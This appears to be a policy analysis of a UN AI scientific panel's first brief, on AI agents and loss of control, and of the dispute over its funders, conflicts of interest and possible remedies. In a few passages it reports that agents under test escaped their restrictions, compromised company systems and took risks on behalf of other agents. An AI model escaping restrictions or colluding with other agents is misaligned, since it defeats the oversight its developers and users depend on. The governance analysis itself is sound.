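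How the panel covers a broad topic can also suggest whose request it followed. If its next chapter on capacity-building dealt mainly with evaluation methods and shared tools, it would be closer to the British request than to the Group of 77's. That would not prove British influence, because a panel made up mostly of computer scientists might prefer to write about evaluation anyway.

It is harder to tell why a topic disappears. If the brief on AI in courts never comes out, only internal records could show whether the panel ran short of time, money or good studies, or whether its members expected trouble from governments whose judges use the technology.

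The panel could remove most of this guesswork by publishing each request with its reply, as the IPCC does with review comments. Anyone could then check which governments got what they asked for. The list would still omit topics that members considered but decided not to propose.

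## The UN AI Panel's first thematic brief and the dispute over its funders

The UN AI Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It covered AI agents, systems that can plan and act on their own towards a goal, and the risk that people will lose control of them. Ressa had not listed this subject among the possible briefs she gave governments in June, and no delegation had asked for it. The panel took it up after a security breach that summer and published the brief as world leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly. Four days later, a journalist accused the panel of close ties to donors who had financed AI companies.

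### How the panel came to write about AI agents

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past their restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another American AI company. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, relies on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR (an independent organisation that tests AI models), and wider research. The panel warned that stopping these agents does not show that people could control more capable ones, but it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It described how fields such as aviation and nuclear power manage dangerous systems but made no recommendations.

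Formally, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chose its own subject. The United Nations FAQ says that members choose the topics of thematic briefs, and in July the panel had promised briefs on developments "as they arise". The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that the UN secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings. But the panel did not explain in the release which members had proposed the subject, or why it came before the briefs on the environment and child safety that were already under discussion in June.

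The European Union had included recent AI developments and cybersecurity in its list of requested briefs, and Russia had asked about control of self-improving AI. These requests explain little of the panel's choice of topic, because the breach would have drawn its attention anyway. Most likely, the panel chose the topic because a striking event matched what some influential members, including Bengio, already cared about.

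This route lets the panel respond quickly to events nobody foresaw. The panel published about two months after the breach, whereas IPBES must receive a request six months before its governments consider it. But this route also favors sudden events over slow problems.

Governments did not ask for the brief, but their calendar affected when it appeared. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reported that the panel released an "advance unedited version" so that leaders would have it for the Assembly's High-Level Week. At the UN, this label usually means that editors and translators have not finished their work on a text, so it does not imply that the scientists skipped their own checks. The panel plans to post updated versions and list the earlier ones, so readers can compare them.

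The speed still had a drawback because, as Oweke had pointed out, thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. METR's report dates from August, so the panel had at most seven weeks to study it.

Governments' reaction to the brief is hard to judge. Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September, according to a photo caption in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson's *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026). Two days earlier, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". That phrase suits the Security Council, but it also brings the panel close to the limits of its mandate, which excludes military AI. Bengio's attendance shows that the subject had reached a powerful political forum, but not that any government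 accepted the brief's findings.

### The argument over the brief's question

In July, Tucker and Dignum had already criticised the panel's account of its topics. In October, they and Ericson objected that the panel had treated the breach mainly as misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. They argued that it was a familiar corporate failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. They would have put more weight on who built and deployed the system, what incentives the builders and deployers had to secure it, and who should pay for the damage.

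They have a good point about language. The panel explained that words like "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour and did not imply a humanlike mind. But it also wrote that agents "willingly" took a risk for the benefit of other agents. Readers who remember that sentence will probably think the agents have humanlike minds, despite the disclaimer.

The accusation that the panel neglected the companies is weaker. The brief traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and access, in a passage that the critics quote. It also discusses civil liability and the difficulties of applying it to advanced AI, such as proving what caused a loss or deciding what counts as reasonable care. The panel could hardly have called for stricter liability, because it is not allowed to recommend policies.

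The critics also argue that the system did exactly what its developers built it to do. It could still be misaligned, because many researchers use that word for a system that pursues what its training rewarded when its developers wanted something else.

The disagreement about emphasis remains. In its press release, the panel called the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", but it described agents adopting goals of their own as the graver concern. If the panel had asked why companies run dangerous tests without adequate security, the same incident could have led to a brief on negligence, insurance and contracts, which would have pointed ministers towards the courts more than towards technical safeguards. This is another example of Parkhurst's issue bias, since a panel made up mostly of computer scientists was likely to ask about the agents.

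### The allegation and the donor list

On 25 September, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation alleging that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the panel has assessed (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). According to Ahmed, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

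An acknowledgement of conflicts could mean that the UN knew of certain interests and had taken steps to manage them, which is the purpose of a disclosure system. It does not by itself show that anyone distorted a report. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed members' declarations before nomination and agreed on measures where necessary, including recusing experts from work affected by an interest. If so, the UN had a way of handling such conflicts before the article appeared, but outsiders still cannot judge how well it worked.

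The panel's public assurances do not settle the allegation about donors either. Four days before the article, the panel had stressed that the UN neither directs its science nor approves its findings, but this addresses only interference by UN officials. The UN's other safeguard, the duty to disclose interests, covers the panel's members but not the organisations that pay for its work.

The panel has named those organisations. In July its secretariat thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, for "financial and in-kind contributions". It added that the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is listed as a donor, and the list does not show whether any of the four donors has financed either company.

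Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the amounts, the split between money and other support, any conditions, and the members' individual declarations were also missing. The amounts matter because four donors who each pay a quarter of the budget have less power over the panel than one who pays nine-tenths of it. Spain may have contributed by hosting the panel's April meeting in Madrid, but the list does not show whether it did.

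The need for donors was clear from the start. The General Assembly had asked for support "within existing resources", and when Secretary-General Guterres presented the proposed members in February, a journalist objected that the UN had no resources to spare. Guterres replied that there would be many ways to fund work of such global interest (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). Two staff members of the UN's digital technology office now handle the panel's fundraising and logistics.

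Tucker and colleagues called the donor list awkward for a panel that warns about AI power becoming concentrated in a few rich countries and companies. Three of the panel's four donors are rich countries, and the fourth, the Omidyar Network, has its roots in technology wealth. They added that this was not evidence of capture. In an editor's note on their article, Tech Policy Press, which published it, disclosed that it has also received money from the Omidyar Network.

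The content of the September brief does not clearly indicate whether donors influenced it. An investor in OpenAI might dislike a brief about an OpenAI test that went wrong. But Tucker and colleagues argued in October that startling accounts of uncontrollable agents help to hype the companies' models. If so, the same investor might be pleased. Only records of how the panel chose the subject and what donors asked for could show whether money played a part.

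Bengio's own interests are better documented. Biographies from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI identify him as Co-President of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to work on safer AI. Kahl reports that the British government awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project Bengio leads. The money comes from a research programme whose advisory board includes him, although the government says the board has no role in choosing which projects to fund.

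A brief that makes governments more worried about controlling AI could help organisations that study the problem, which is a reason to ask how the panel chose the subject. But Bengio had warned about the problem before he founded LawZero, so the possible benefit is not evidence that he chose the subject to help it. Kahl says he is asking questions rather than making allegations, and he directs the questions at the institutions that appoint Bengio.

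### What conflict-of-interest rules can catch

International bodies differ mainly in who examines an expert's interests. Some have officials or a committee review them privately, and others make them public.

| Body | Main safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel | Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests | A job or investment that conflicts with a member's duties | Anything officials overlook, because outsiders cannot check the declarations |
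| IPCC | A standing committee reviews each person's confidential disclosure | Interests that make someone unsuitable for a role | Errors of judgement by the committee |
| World Health Organization | Disclosure of members' interests before meetings and reports | A recent interest in the matter at hand | Interests that influenced the decision to take up the matter |
| European Medicines Agency | A searchable public database of members' declarations | Omissions that journalists or other scientists recognise | Ties that the form does not ask about |
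| EU AI Act's scientific panel | Limits on work for AI providers, and published declarations | Employment by an AI company, before or during a member's term | Pressure from the officials who request the panel's work |

The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest rules after critics found errors in its 2007 report, including a badly wrong date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010 and found that it had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders and authors. The council recommended a rigorous one, and governments adopted a policy the following year.

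Experts may be franker about a spouse's shares or a former employer if their declarations stay confidential, but everyone else then has to trust the committee that reviews them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its members' forms, so a reporter can compare them with company records and ask about any gaps. If the UN published its members' declarations, readers could check at least the part of Ahmed's allegation that concerns members' own ties.

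The strictest rules apply to the scientific panel of up to 60 experts that advises on enforcing the EU's AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) bars the experts from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. They must declare anything that others might reasonably perceive as a conflict, including the circumstances of close relatives, and update their declarations when those circumstances change. The secretariat publishes the declarations with the experts' CVs, and the AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, can dismiss a member who breaks the requirements.

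These rules would be hard to reconcile with the UN AI Panel's current membership, which includes five company employees. The stricter European approach makes sense because the EU's experts help enforce a law that AI companies must follow. Without these rules, an expert from one of those companies might help investigate a competitor or their own employer.

However, the EU panel is less independent of public officials. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly provide its secretariat, which also manages conflicts of interest. The Commission appoints members to particular tasks after consulting the panel's chair. Members can start work on their own initiative, but much of the agenda will come from the AI Office, which they advise. The UN's rules do more than the EU's to keep officials away from the choice of topics, but less to keep companies out.

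None of the five systems is good at detecting influence over which topics experts choose. A disclosure form can show that an expert owns shares in a chip company, but not that an expert has spent twenty years working on one danger and sincerely considers it more urgent than the others. That belief is not misconduct, and may be why the UN appointed the expert, but it can determine which brief comes first.

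Political ties can be equally hard to declare. Digital Watch noted in *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* that Ukraine's complaint in February concerned an expert whom Russia had nominated. A declaration can list a job at a state-owned bank, but it cannot show whether someone feels obliged to the government that nominated them.

### What the proposed remedies would cost

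In July, Tucker and colleagues proposed three changes that go beyond disclosure: a standing committee with rules on recusal, funding that donors cannot tie to particular work, and a firewall between the panel's science and its secretariat. The panel would not have to expel industry members, though strict recusal could leave some members with little to do.

Pooled funding would not reduce the panel's expertise. Donors would pay into a common fund, and the panel would decide how to spend it. A government could no longer, for example, pay for a brief on AI in manufacturing and expect the panel to finish it before a brief on child safety. Some donors may give less if they cannot choose what their money buys, which is a serious drawback for a panel with no secure budget. Pooling also would not protect the panel if a large donor left. The IPCC has a common trust fund, and it still ran short of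 money after the United States withdrew.

The firewall would address a problem that governments had noticed. Oweke recalls that they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The eventual arrangement includes staff from other agencies, but Gill, who heads the technology office, coordinates it. His office raises money for the panel, handles its press enquiries and will coordinate the 2027 Dialogue, so it has an interest in the panel being visible and its reports being useful to the Dialogue.

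The panel already has some separation from this office. Its drafters from the UN University answer to the panel on substance, although they must follow the secretariat's timelines and share their work with it. A separate secretariat would cost money and take time to set up. A cheaper first step would be to have the fundraising and publicity staff report to the panel's Co-Chairs and leave logistics, such as booking rooms, to the technology office.

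Recusal is the remedy most likely to deprive the panel of expertise. None of the five members employed by companies works for OpenAI, but their employers all develop AI, and Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI. A strict committee might therefore have kept all five away from the September brief because their employers either compete with OpenAI or have a stake in it. The same reasoning would exclude them from most work on advanced AI, where their knowledge of how companies train and test models is most useful.

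A narrower rule, under which members stand aside only from chapters that affect their employers, would have fewer drawbacks than a complete ban on company employees. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) describes Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, an Ethiopian member, as a principal research scientist at a Microsoft lab that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health. He could stand aside from a chapter on Microsoft's market power and still write about AI in clinics. A complete ban would lose that knowledge and remove an African scientist from a panel that is supposed to represent countries at every level of development.

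Before governments created the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested another compromise, which would have allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group and set up separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. The present panel has seven working groups and five company employees, so it could exceed that limit only if at least four of those employees joined the same group. The limit would therefore prevent them from dominating a group, such as one on security, with almost no loss of expertise.

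The panel could also get technical knowledge from companies without giving their employees a seat, by inviting comments on drafts as the International AI Safety Report does. Reviewers would see a draft only after someone had chosen its subject, so this would protect the agenda from company influence better than membership does. But the panel would lose people who might recognise an important development before their employers announce it.

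Recusal works poorly for choosing topics, because nearly every possible brief affects some members' employers or the research on which others have built their careers. If everyone with an interest stood aside, too few people would be left to choose. Tucker and colleagues also asked the panel to publish how it selects its priorities, which is a better remedy. A short note in each brief could name the members who proposed the subject, list the alternatives and explain why they were deferred. In September, this would have taken perhaps half a page, without requiring any expert to step aside.
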